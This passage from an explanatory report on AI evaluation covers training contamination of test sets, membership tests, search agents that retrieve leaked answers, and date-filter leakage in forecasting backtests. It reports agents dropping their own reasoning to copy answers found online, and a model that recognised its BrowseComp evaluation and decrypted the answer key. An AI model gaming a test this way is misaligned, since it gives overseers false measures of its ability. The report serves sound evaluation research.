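It can also be unclear which page copied which. Tang and colleagues couldn't tell whether PCauto's bicycle article came before or after the network's version, or which page had supplied Wenxin's claim. They could show that the pages shared text, but not that anyone had paid for a particular article.

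Audits of product advice need this work most, because sellers profit directly from the pages that auditors would use as evidence. Health audits are also at risk. Health products accounted for 17 percent of the network's promotion of lesser-known brands, and Allaham and Diakopoulos found in their audit that AI-written pages made up a larger share of the sources cited on health than on politics or the environment. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an earlier study of medical websites in which readers judged the more heavily optimized pages to be less expert.

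In the first hours of a breaking news story, there may be only one report for other outlets to copy. LiveNewsBench's list of accepted outlets keeps out most propaganda and spam. But if five of those outlets rely on the same news agency, they can all repeat its mistake, and having a model answer the question twice from their articles won't reveal it.

Tracing works best when it leads to a record that doesn't depend on the people promoting the claim. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants whether a stock-advisory firm in the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the firm's regulatory penalty, even though the network had published articles defending similar firms. An auditor could check the penalty with the regulator without counting web pages.

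A claim can be false even when the auditor has traced it to its origin. A study can be wrong, and an official record can contain an error that every later page repeats. In a data void, the earliest source the auditor can find may be an anonymous article with no supporting evidence. The auditor should then count the claim as "not found", however many pages repeat it, unless evidence from outside the web can settle it.

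## Test data that the model was trained on

An accurate, original web page can still be a poor source of test questions, because the model may have learned from it. *Training contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. It adds to the "item not independent of the model" term in the error formula.

Contamination comes in degrees. If a quiz asked the invented question "Who designed the Aldmoor Bridge, which opened in 1931?", the training data might include an *exact copy*, a *near copy* with different punctuation or a changed word, or a *rewording* such as "Name the engineer behind the 1931 Aldmoor crossing." It might also include only the *source page without the question*, such as an encyclopedia article about the bridge. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) adds later discussion of a test as another form.

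Whether training on the source page counts as contamination depends on what the audit measures. Learning the answer from an encyclopedia article is fine if the audit measures what the model knows, but in an audit of search or reasoning, the model could recall the answer instead of finding it or working it out.

It also matters whether the training data included only the test questions or their answers too. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) calls these two cases input contamination and input-and-label contamination. *DCR* (2025) likewise treats them as separate levels.

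### Why web-retrieved sets are prone to it

The pages that are easiest to find are often the ones that people copy most, and developers collect training text from the same web. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, measured the overlap for six multiple-choice tests. They searched Bing for each question with its correct answer, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. These were the shares of questions they found there, in percent:

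| Test | Where the questions came from | Found | Found with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Chinese exams | 45.8 | 40.6 |
| MMLU | Exams | 29.1 | 24.3 |
| ARC | Exams | 28.7 | 24.1 |
| HellaSwag | Mainly WikiHow | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | ConceptNet, a knowledge database | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Winogrande | Written from scratch | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Li and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag has more copies than CommonsenseQA because WikiHow is more popular than ConceptNet. Two sources aren't enough to establish that, but the low figure for Winogrande also fits their explanation. Exam questions spread because people share and discuss them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions among the routes into training data.

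The overlap also grows. HellaSwag's share rose by 8.3 points from the 2017–2020 crawls to the 2020–2023 crawls. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that the next crawl can contaminate a test that is clean today.

### What it does to a score

Suppose a model answers 95 percent of the questions it saw in training correctly and 60 percent of the others, and a fifth of the test questions are ones it saw. Its score is

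$$0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.60=0.67,$$

or 67 percent. If the seen questions are otherwise no easier than the rest, its accuracy on new questions is 60 percent, and the test overstates it by 7 points. That error is the share of seen questions times the gain from seeing them, $0.2\times0.35$. A second model that saw none of the questions and scored 64 percent would rank lower, although it is better at answering new ones.

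The gain can be much smaller than 35 points. A model can memorize an item without using it to answer, a distinction Braun takes from Magar and Schwartz. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 14 points higher on the contaminated part of C-Eval than on the clean part, and up to 7 points higher for HellaSwag, but hardly higher for MMLU. Even these differences may not be due to contamination, because widely copied questions may also be easier.

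*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling which items a model saw. It used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made the right answer depend on an invented fact that nobody could work out from the task. One copy of each model then trained on the facts for half the tasks, and another copy on the facts for the other half. The copies scored about 25 percent, which is chance, on tasks whose facts they had not seen, and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on the others, depending on the model and the programming language. Exposure alone can therefore raise a score. However, training repeated each fact dozens of times, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to the effect of a page that occurs once in a huge corpus.

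In a capability test, contamination usually makes the model look more capable than it is. If the capability is dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, the audit overstates the danger.

Contamination can bias a safety test in either direction, depending on what the model learned along with the prompt. A model that has learned to refuse published attack prompts looks safer than it is, but if the training data contained a prompt followed by harmful text, the measured failure rate could be too high. This could happen with RealToxicityPrompts, since a model trained on the web pages used to build the dataset might complete a toxic sentence from memory. An auditor who knows only that a safety set is contaminated therefore cannot tell which way to correct the result.

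### Reworded copies

Developers usually try to remove test items from their training data by searching for matching strings of text, but this method misses reworded items. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) calls their presence in the training data evasive contamination. Someone may disguise test items on purpose to raise a model's leaderboard rank. It can also happen by accident, when a model trains on another model's output that closely resembles a test, or on forum posts that rephrase the questions.

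In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for *semantic duplicates*, training examples so close in substance to a test item that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They compared texts by numerical representations of their meaning and had a language model judge the closest matches. They covered only 1 percent of the data from the first stage of training, but all the data from later stages. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. Together, the filters that developers have described and other standard filters would have removed 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP ones.

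This definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is a different function that does the same thing. Knowing how to flatten lists is a useful programming skill, so it is debatable whether to call this contamination.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked whether gains carried over to related tests. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, while the score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat. That suggests the model had learned the test rather than how to reason in general, but the evidence is weak because the model scored close to chance on the detective puzzles throughout. With MBPP, accuracy on another programming test rose from 55 to 67 percent, which looks more like real learning. With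 ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewordings barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

The MuSR experiment also shows that a common check for contamination, comparing a model's accuracy on seen and unseen items, can fail. After training on exact copies of half the problems, the model scored 87.9 percent on that half and 87.3 percent on the other. An auditor who compared the halves would conclude that contamination had added less than one percentage point, although both halves had gained about 21.

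In a more realistic version, the researchers added four reworded copies of each seen item per 10,000 training examples, a rate they estimated from MBPP. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained on clean data, though part of Olmo's gap arose because its clean version got worse during training. The result shows what duplicates at that rate could do, but the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's real data, so it doesn't show that any published MuSR score is inflated.

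Some auditors test for contamination by rewording the questions and seeing whether the score drops, but a contaminated model may show little or no drop. In Singh's experiment, the gain was nearly as large after paraphrasing, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after a change to the structure of the data or code. A drop may also have another cause. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes fail a paraphrase of a question they had answered correctly, but in many other cases succeed on a paraphrase after failing the original. An auditor should count changes in both directions, since they suggest memorized wording only if clearly more answers go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

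### Using the web to decide what was in training

Researchers who study memorization start with a text that a model produced and want to know whether it came from undisclosed training data. Two well-known studies used the public web as a substitute for that data.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages linked from Reddit. They generated 600,000 passages and picked 1,800 that showed statistical signs of memorization, such as being far more predictable to GPT-2 than to a smaller model. They then searched Google by hand and counted a passage as memorized if a distinctive part of it exactly matched a web page. OpenAI later compared all 1,800 passages with the actual training data, and the final count was 604 memorized passages. This comparison could confirm that text found on Google had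 been in the training data, but the researchers note that it couldn't reveal memorized passages they had missed.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the search. They combined four public training datasets into a nine-terabyte corpus and counted an output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row (a token is a word or part of one) matched the corpus exactly. To choose that length, they checked news articles written after the largest datasets. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They then asked the model behind the free version of ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes switched to other text, some of it copied from training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different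 memorized passages.

This rule makes false matches very unlikely, but it misses many real ones. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their corpus. Some of the difference arises because they accepted nearly exact copies, which the rule rejects, but much of it probably comes from pages that the corpus lacked.

Estimates of completeness can also be wrong. Nasr and colleagues had calculated, from how matches increased as they enlarged the corpus, that doubling it would reveal about 20 percent more memorized text and that their count was nearly complete. The Google search found 114 percent more. Their calculation assumed that any added data would resemble the data they already had.

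Text missing from Google's results may still have been in the training data, so the other 344 outputs may be new or copied. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) point out in *OLMoTrace* that search engines may drop results for efficiency or profit. A page may have disappeared since a developer collected it. Developers also train on licensed books, private data and text from other models, which may never have been on a public page.

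Finding a text online doesn't prove that a model trained on it, because the page may be newer than the training data or the developer may have filtered it out. Li and colleagues found 54 Winogrande questions through Bing, but only 14 of them were on pages in Common Crawl.

Missed copies limit how well an auditor can clean a test set. In the example above, 200 of 1,000 questions were in the training data. Suppose a web search finds half of these, about the proportion that Nasr and colleagues' corpus found of what Google did. The auditor removes 100 questions, leaving 100 seen and 800 unseen, and the new score is

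$$\frac{100\times0.95+800\times0.60}{900}\approx0.639.$$

The score falls from 67 to 64 percent, still 4 points too high, and the auditor now believes the set is clean.

### Membership tests and the date problem

*Membership tests* guess whether a text was in a model's training data without needing a copy of that data. They rely on the model's behavior, such as the probability it gives to each word. To find out how well a test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). A popular set called WikiMIA uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

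Das, Zhang and Tramèr checked whether anyone needs the model to tell these groups apart. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built simple classifiers that looked only at the text and never queried a model. On all eight sets they examined, these did better than the best published membership test. These are four of the results, as the percentage of members found:

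| Set | False alarms allowed | Best membership test | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5 | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1 | 18.8 | 55.1 |
| LAION-MI (captioned pictures) | 1 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| arXiv papers, adjacent months | 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

For WikiMIA, a rule that only compared the dates mentioned in each text found 52.3 percent of members, more than the best membership test. Counting words worked even better, because pages from different years differ in vocabulary as well as in dates. Even a one-month difference can matter. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which came out in March, or a file label used for a conference with a March deadline.

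The membership tests may have detected some memorization, but results on these sets can't confirm it, because a test could score well just by detecting how old the text is. When members and non-members come from the same source and period, most of the apparent success disappears. Braun cites an earlier study by Duan and colleagues in which such tests did barely better than chance on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

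Braun describes three fair ways to get a comparison set. A developer can randomly withhold half of a collection from training, which is the only exact method. Someone can commission a matching set, as with GSM1k, whose math problems were written to match those of the older GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers. Or researchers can use a part of a training corpus that its creators had set aside. Most tests have no such comparison set. *FiMMIA* (2025) examined newer collections of text and images and found that most still had severe differences between members and non-members. The one exception was LAION-MI, whose two groups are hard to tell apart on average, although Das and colleagues could still identify some unusual members.

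Tests for contamination can also miss it. Braun tried to detect contamination from patterns inside the network instead of its output, and found no sign of it even in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. The same result from an unknown model would therefore not show that it was clean.

When auditors compare a model's scores on old and new web-retrieved questions, they can't tell from the scores alone what caused a difference. If a model gets 80 percent on questions from 2022 and 65 percent on questions from this month, it may have memorized some of the old ones, but the new ones may also be harder or about subjects that few pages cover yet.

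### Search agents that already know the answer

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares old and new questions and does check that they are equally hard. It studies search agents, which are models that look for answers on the web over many steps. The standard test for them is BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require long searches. Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four tries. Six models averaged 26.1 percent.

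The paper argues that agents often use the web to confirm a guess. The researchers traced the origin of each search query and found that more than half were based on something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

In another experiment, the agents could search a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answer. Their average score was 6.2 percent, compared with 26.1 percent without searching. The researchers interpret this as a sign that agents depend on confirmation. But some of the remaining documents were meant to mislead them, and an agent that drops a correct guess because it finds no support may be acting sensibly, even though this lowers its score.

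These results don't mean that the BrowseComp questions were in the training data. According to the paper, a model with broad knowledge can answer questions it has never seen. Training on the source page without the question, one of the degrees described above, is enough for a model to answer it.

To remove that advantage, the researchers had people write 335 new questions, each with at least one clue from the previous 90 days, and left out widely reported events. Without search tools, every model scored below 2 percent on these questions. People who tried both sets using only web search solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones.

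With search tools, 11 models, none of them among today's strongest, scored between 51 and 77 percent on BrowseComp and between 28 and 43 percent on the new questions. Scores dropped by 14 to 36 points, and some models changed rank. GLM 5.1 led DeepSeek v3.2 by 68.0 to 51.4 percent on BrowseComp but trailed it by 33.9 to 37.6 percent on the new questions. The two rankings were still fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.74.

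Since people found the two sets equally hard, models' prior knowledge probably explains much of the drop. The new questions also draw heavily on records of software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes, which models may search less well than people do, and this may explain some of the drop. An auditor can repeat the simplest part of this study on any test set by running the model once without search tools. The new questions will need replacing as later models train on pages from 2026.

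### Searching the training data itself

Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace for models whose training data is public. It finds the longest passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in that data. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one of the OLMo models in about 4.5 seconds per answer, because the researchers sorted the text in advance. In one correct answer to a math competition problem, the tool matched a line that calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which the model could easily have produced without copying. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output.

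Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, applied exact search to test sets. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including two training datasets and three crawls from early 2025, and split each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters. The contamination of an item is the share of its strings that occur anywhere in the text:

$$\eta=\frac{\text{strings found at least once}}{\text{all strings in the item}}.$$

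An item counts as clean if $\eta$ is below 20 percent, dirty if it is 80 percent or more, and suspicious in between. Of 24 widely used tests, 12 had noticeable contamination, up to 40 percent for the reading test SQuAD. For reading tests, however, the researchers searched for the passage, not the question, so many of the SQuAD matches may be copies of the source page without the questions. The researchers also run a public bulletin that tracks contamination in new crawls.

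Exact search still misses rewordings. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) can find similar wording in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens, though its main tests used phrases of at most ten tokens. Searching by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, can catch a completely reworded question but needs much more computing power, which is why they covered so little of the early training data.

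Even exact search can find serious mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data, even though the Olmo team had filtered the data. The team had also reported the model's ZebraLogic score. It has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the error only because the data was public, and Spiesberger and colleagues worry that criticizing Olmo for it would discourage other developers from being as open.

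A developer can allow this kind of check without publishing its data. OpenAI did so for GPT-2 when it searched the model's training data for Carlini and colleagues' 1,800 passages. An auditor of a closed model could ask for the same search on the test items and report the method and the number of matches alongside the score. The auditor would have to trust the developer to run the search properly and reveal the test items to the developer, so it is best to ask only after the test.

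## Test answers that the model finds while searching

A model that can search the web during a test may find the test item, its answer or later information, even if the test was kept out of its training data. This is called *search-time contamination*. Like training contamination, it adds to the "item not independent of the model" term in the error formula.

An audit of a search agent is meant to make it search, but the agent may find a copy of the test's answers. Suppose it has to find out who designed the Aldmoor Bridge, an invented example. If it finds the name in a history of local engineering, it has done what the question asked. If it copies the name from a page that lists the quiz questions with their answers, its right answer is no evidence that it could handle a question nobody has posted. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and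 defines it as retrieving a page that contains clues to the answer because the page derives from the test itself.

A test can be clean in one run and contaminated in the next, depending on what the model retrieves. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that the creators of a test therefore can't certify in advance that it is clean, so auditors have to check every run. Even a test released after a model's training cutoff is vulnerable, and a private test becomes vulnerable as soon as someone puts a copy online.

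### Copies on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on SimpleQA, GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. They logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any page's address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test. Hugging Face is a website where researchers share datasets and models. The agents retrieved such pages for 3.4 percent of HLE questions, 1.0 to 1.2 percent of SimpleQA questions and 1.9 to 4.2 percent of GPQA questions.

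The rule can produce both false matches and misses. For HLE, it looked for the letters "hle", so it would have matched a dataset about athletes. It also missed renamed copies and copies on other sites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hardly ever retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The rates therefore describe only Perplexity's agents in mid-2025.

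In one log, an agent worked out a wrong answer, then found a copy of HLE that a third party had uploaded. It compared the two answers and chose the uploaded one. This agent was over 20 points more accurate on the flagged HLE questions than on the others. Because the flagged questions might have been easier, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on the same questions fell by about 15 points.

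Only 3.4 percent of questions were affected, so a loss of 15 points on those lowers the score on the whole test by about half a point. This figure is rough because the abstract of a later version of *Search-Time Data Contamination* mentions the drop without giving its size. Half a point would not reverse the 2.2-point lead that the researchers cite for one OpenAI model over another, but it could reverse a closer result.

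On GPQA, the agents were no more accurate on flagged questions than on the others, but one agent's accuracy on its flagged questions fell when the researchers reran the test with Hugging Face blocked. Those questions were presumably harder than average, which hid the benefit of the leak in the simpler comparison.

### Three levels of leakage

A page on Hugging Face may contain the questions without the answers, and an agent may see the page's address without opening the page. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of contamination in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In *benchmark metadata leakage*, the search results include addresses connected with the test. In *question-context leakage*, a retrieved page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it was based on, but not the answer. In *explicit answer leakage*, the page contains both the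 question and its correct answer.

The researchers tested Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical and biological question sets. Tongyi is an open agent, and outsiders can read its searches and reasoning in full.

They checked for metadata leakage by comparing web addresses with a list of patterns. The list includes dataset names and homework sites, but also all of GitHub and words as common as "test" and "question", so a page about a liver function test could match. For question leakage, they measured the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question. For answer leakage, they used the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro to decide whether a page showed the exact question with its correct answer. Human reviewers confirmed about 95 percent of the cases it flagged on the MedQA question set and all of those it flagged on another set, Medbullets. It also found 83 percent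 of the leaks that people had identified on Medbullets, though there were very few.

The next table combines the paper's results for its subgroups. The last column is the agent's overall accuracy minus its accuracy on the questions without a leaked answer.

| Test | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy, leaked (%) | Accuracy, not leaked (%) | Difference to total score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
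| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 97.1 | 91.1 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 | 97.6 | 94.4 | 0.2 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 94.9 | 84.7 | 2.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 73.9 | 40.3 | 0.3 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 | 100 | 23.3 | 1.5 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 88.9 | 75.8 | 0.4 |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, has by far the highest leak rate, at almost a quarter of its questions. Wang and colleagues write that accuracy exceeds 95 percent once an answer leaks, however hard the test. This is true or nearly true for four of the six sets. On MedXpertQA, whose questions have ten options each, the agent still got about a quarter of the leaked questions wrong.

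The paper's headline claim is that contamination inflates scores by up to 4 points. This figure appears to come from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8 percent overall and 20.8 percent on questions without metadata leakage. But only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so leaked answers could have added at most 2 points to the overall score.

### Whether leaked questions are equally hard

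The 4-point figure depends on Wang and colleagues' stated assumption that questions with and without leakage are about equally hard. Their own MedQA results cast doubt on it, because the agent scored 88.0 percent on questions with metadata leakage and 92.8 percent on those without. Applied to MedQA, the subtraction that gives 4 points on HLE-149 would imply that leakage lowered the score by 1.5 points.

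A likelier explanation is that the agent searches longer when a question is hard, and each extra search is another chance to find an address on the list. Difficulty would then cause both the leakage and the errors. The last column of the table has the same weakness, because it also depends on leaked and unleaked questions being equally hard.

Following the agent through a single question avoids most of this problem. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19 percent of the time when it found a leaked answer, and 79 percent of the time one turn later. Some of that jump is artificial, because turns where the agent had not yet proposed an answer counted as wrong. Some of the websites also listed the options in a different order, which misled the agent at first. Still, the logs include clear cases of copying. In one, the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg, dropped its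 line of reasoning and adopted the site's answer.

Wang and colleagues also used survival analysis, a method for studying how soon an event happens, to estimate how leakage changes the agent's chance of reaching a right answer at each turn. After an explicit answer leak, that chance was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high, depending on the test. After metadata leakage, it was lower on five of the six tests, which again suggests that an address alone is weak evidence of whether the agent benefited.

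A high leakage rate can also inflate a score very little. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without. Leaks could add little because the model already did so well without search, perhaps because it had memorized the answers in training. On a test where the model does poorly without search, the same leakage rate could inflate the score enough to make it useless.

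The leakage rate also depends on what the agent can search. Valyu, an agent that uses curated sources, had no leaks on those 100 MedQA questions. PubMedQA questions come from abstracts in a medical archive that Valyu does search, and it had leaks on most of the 100 tested (65 percent in one part of the paper and 78 percent in another). An auditor therefore can't reuse a leakage rate measured with a different search tool.

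### A model that recognized its test

Encrypting the answers makes accidental leaks less likely, but a capable agent may still decrypt them. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's model worked out during the BrowseComp test that it was being evaluated, identified the test and decrypted the answer key.

The effect on the total score was small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an improved check flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, Anthropic also flagged 11 questions. The agents solved five of them on the second run, and the score fell from 82.62 to 82.07 percent.

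The way an auditor corrects for a leak affects the score. Rerunning the questions lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.24 points. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9, even though the model could solve most of the questions without the leaked answers. Anthropic marked flagged answers wrong in its single-agent results. This is cheaper than rerunning the questions but can make the score too low, while leaving the answers uncorrected makes it too high.

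### Answers from the future

A model can find a test's answers online even if the test itself isn't there. For example, coding tests often ask a model to fix an old bug in public software, and the corrected version is online. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found models looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1 percent of their logs for one such test.

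The problem is much worse in tests of forecasting. The sound way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait, which can take months or years. Researchers who want faster results use *backtesting*. They take a question whose outcome is already known, limit the model's search to pages from before a cutoff date, and ask the model to predict the outcome. Most enforce the cutoff with an ordinary search engine's date filter.

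El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each, and collected about 100 pages per question using Google's date filter. The cutoff was the day the question opened. They did the same on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page gave away. These were the shares of questions with at least one such page, in percent:

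| Most revealing page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of the outcome, or the answer itself | 71.0 | 81.2 |
| The answer itself | 41.0 | 54.8 |

About a third of all pages contained some information from after the cutoff. The share was 46 percent for questions that opened in 2021 and 27 percent for those from 2025, as expected if pages accumulate later information. The model gave the same rating as people on 76 percent of the 134 pages that both rated, and most disagreements were between neighboring levels.

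### How later information gets past a date filter

The researchers describe four ways this happens.

The simplest way for an answer to get past a date filter is that someone updates an old page. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a database of missile launches that was first published in 2017 but had since been updated to list launches through 2023.

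Newer content next to an old article can also reveal the answer. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023, which settled the question.

In the third case, the page reveals the answer through an omission. A question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search results included a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that mentioned no war. Because the timeline extends past 2024, a model can infer that the answer is no.

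Finally, the date on the page can be wrong. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one search result had a last-updated date of 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined in 2023. Some auditors check page dates as well as using the search engine's date filter, but this page would have passed both checks.

### What the leaks do to a forecaster's score

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*. If a model gives an event probability $p$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is

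$$(p-y)^2.$$

The overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. With only clean pages, it scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With only pages that gave the answer or strong evidence for it, it scored 0.108, the score a forecaster would get by always giving the correct outcome a 67 percent probability.

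That drop exaggerates the damage to a typical backtest. The researchers chose these 93 questions because each had a page that revealed the answer, and they showed the model only the leaky pages. In an ordinary test, the model would get about five such pages mixed with dozens of clean ones and might overlook them. If its score fell by the full 0.134 on 41 percent of questions and stayed the same on the rest, its average would fall from 0.242 to about 0.19. The same model also rated the pages and made the forecasts, so if it misread a page as revealing the answer when rating it, it would have misread the page again when forecasting.

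Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, found even more leakage with search tools sold to developers of AI agents. They ran searches on 60 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and saved the results while the questions were still open. After the questions were settled, they repeated the searches with and without each tool's date filter.

| Search tool | Outcome revealed, no filter (% of questions) | Outcome revealed, with filter (%) | Brier score with filter |
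|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87 | 60 | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90 | 92 | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results) | 73 | 43 | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90 | no suitable filter | – |

Exa's filter removed the results that Exa itself had dated after the cutoff but let through undated ones, which made up 61 percent. On the saved results, the same forecasting model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.224. (The judge flagged 10 percent of questions even there, mostly because the deciding fact was already public or because of false alarms.)

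An auditor who trusted the Exa filter would have wrongly concluded from the score of 0.080 that a language model could easily beat the market. In the full set of 144 settled questions, market prices shortly before the events scored 0.176, and none of the models did better on saved results.

### Old pages in today's order

Saving pages before the outcome is known keeps their content from changing, but the choice of which pages the model sees can still change. For example, the benchmark Bench to the Future stores pages before its questions are settled. According to El Lahib and colleagues, it uses a live Google search to select and order the stored pages it returns.

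Suppose five people are candidates to lead a company, and an auditor has stored 20 articles about each. Before the appointment, a search would have returned two articles about each candidate in its top ten. After one of them gets the job, people read and link to the old articles about that person, and the same search now returns six of them in its top ten. Every article is genuine and unchanged, but a model that judged the candidates by how often they appear would give the winner a 60 percent chance instead of 20. Its Brier score on whether that person would be appointed would improve from 0.64 to 0.16.

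In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe two real date-limited searches whose results later events may have shaped. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned an article about how the Electoral College works, though few people connected that date with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. They acknowledge that they can't prove later events shaped the ranking, since nobody saved the results from 2018.

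Deleting the pages that reveal an outcome introduces another bias. Before someone updated a page with the outcome, it may have contained evidence that would have misled a forecaster. The filter removes the whole page, including that evidence, so the forecaster works from an unusually helpful set of old pages. Its score is then too good, even though no answer has leaked.

The choice of questions can give away answers even if the model doesn't search. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 could include this question only if the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, allowed this kind of shortcut. They propose keeping only questions for which the auditor could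 have confirmed any of the possible outcomes by the time of the backtest.

### Forecasts from corrected data

Numbers change after publication too. A 2026 *Nature* study by Aygün and colleagues tested a Google system that writes forecasting programs. In a backtest on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, its forecasts had an average error score of 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Google's system therefore appeared to be 11 percent better.

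The CDC forecast used the figures available each week, some of which were incomplete because hospitals reported late. Google's system used the corrected figures from the end of the season. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the most recent figure was later revised. Where it changed by no more than 1 percent, the two systems did equally well. Where it changed by more than 25 percent, Google's system was 31 percent better. The nine forecasts with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of Google's total advantage.

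This is strong evidence that the advantage came from the corrected data. Matching the CDC forecast is still impressive, so the result doesn't show that the system was poor. A revised version later submitted forecasts in real time during the 2025–26 season and led the rankings for all three diseases it covered. Bracher and Funk recommend testing in real time and, for any backtest, reconstructing the data as they stood on each date.

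### Choosing a repair

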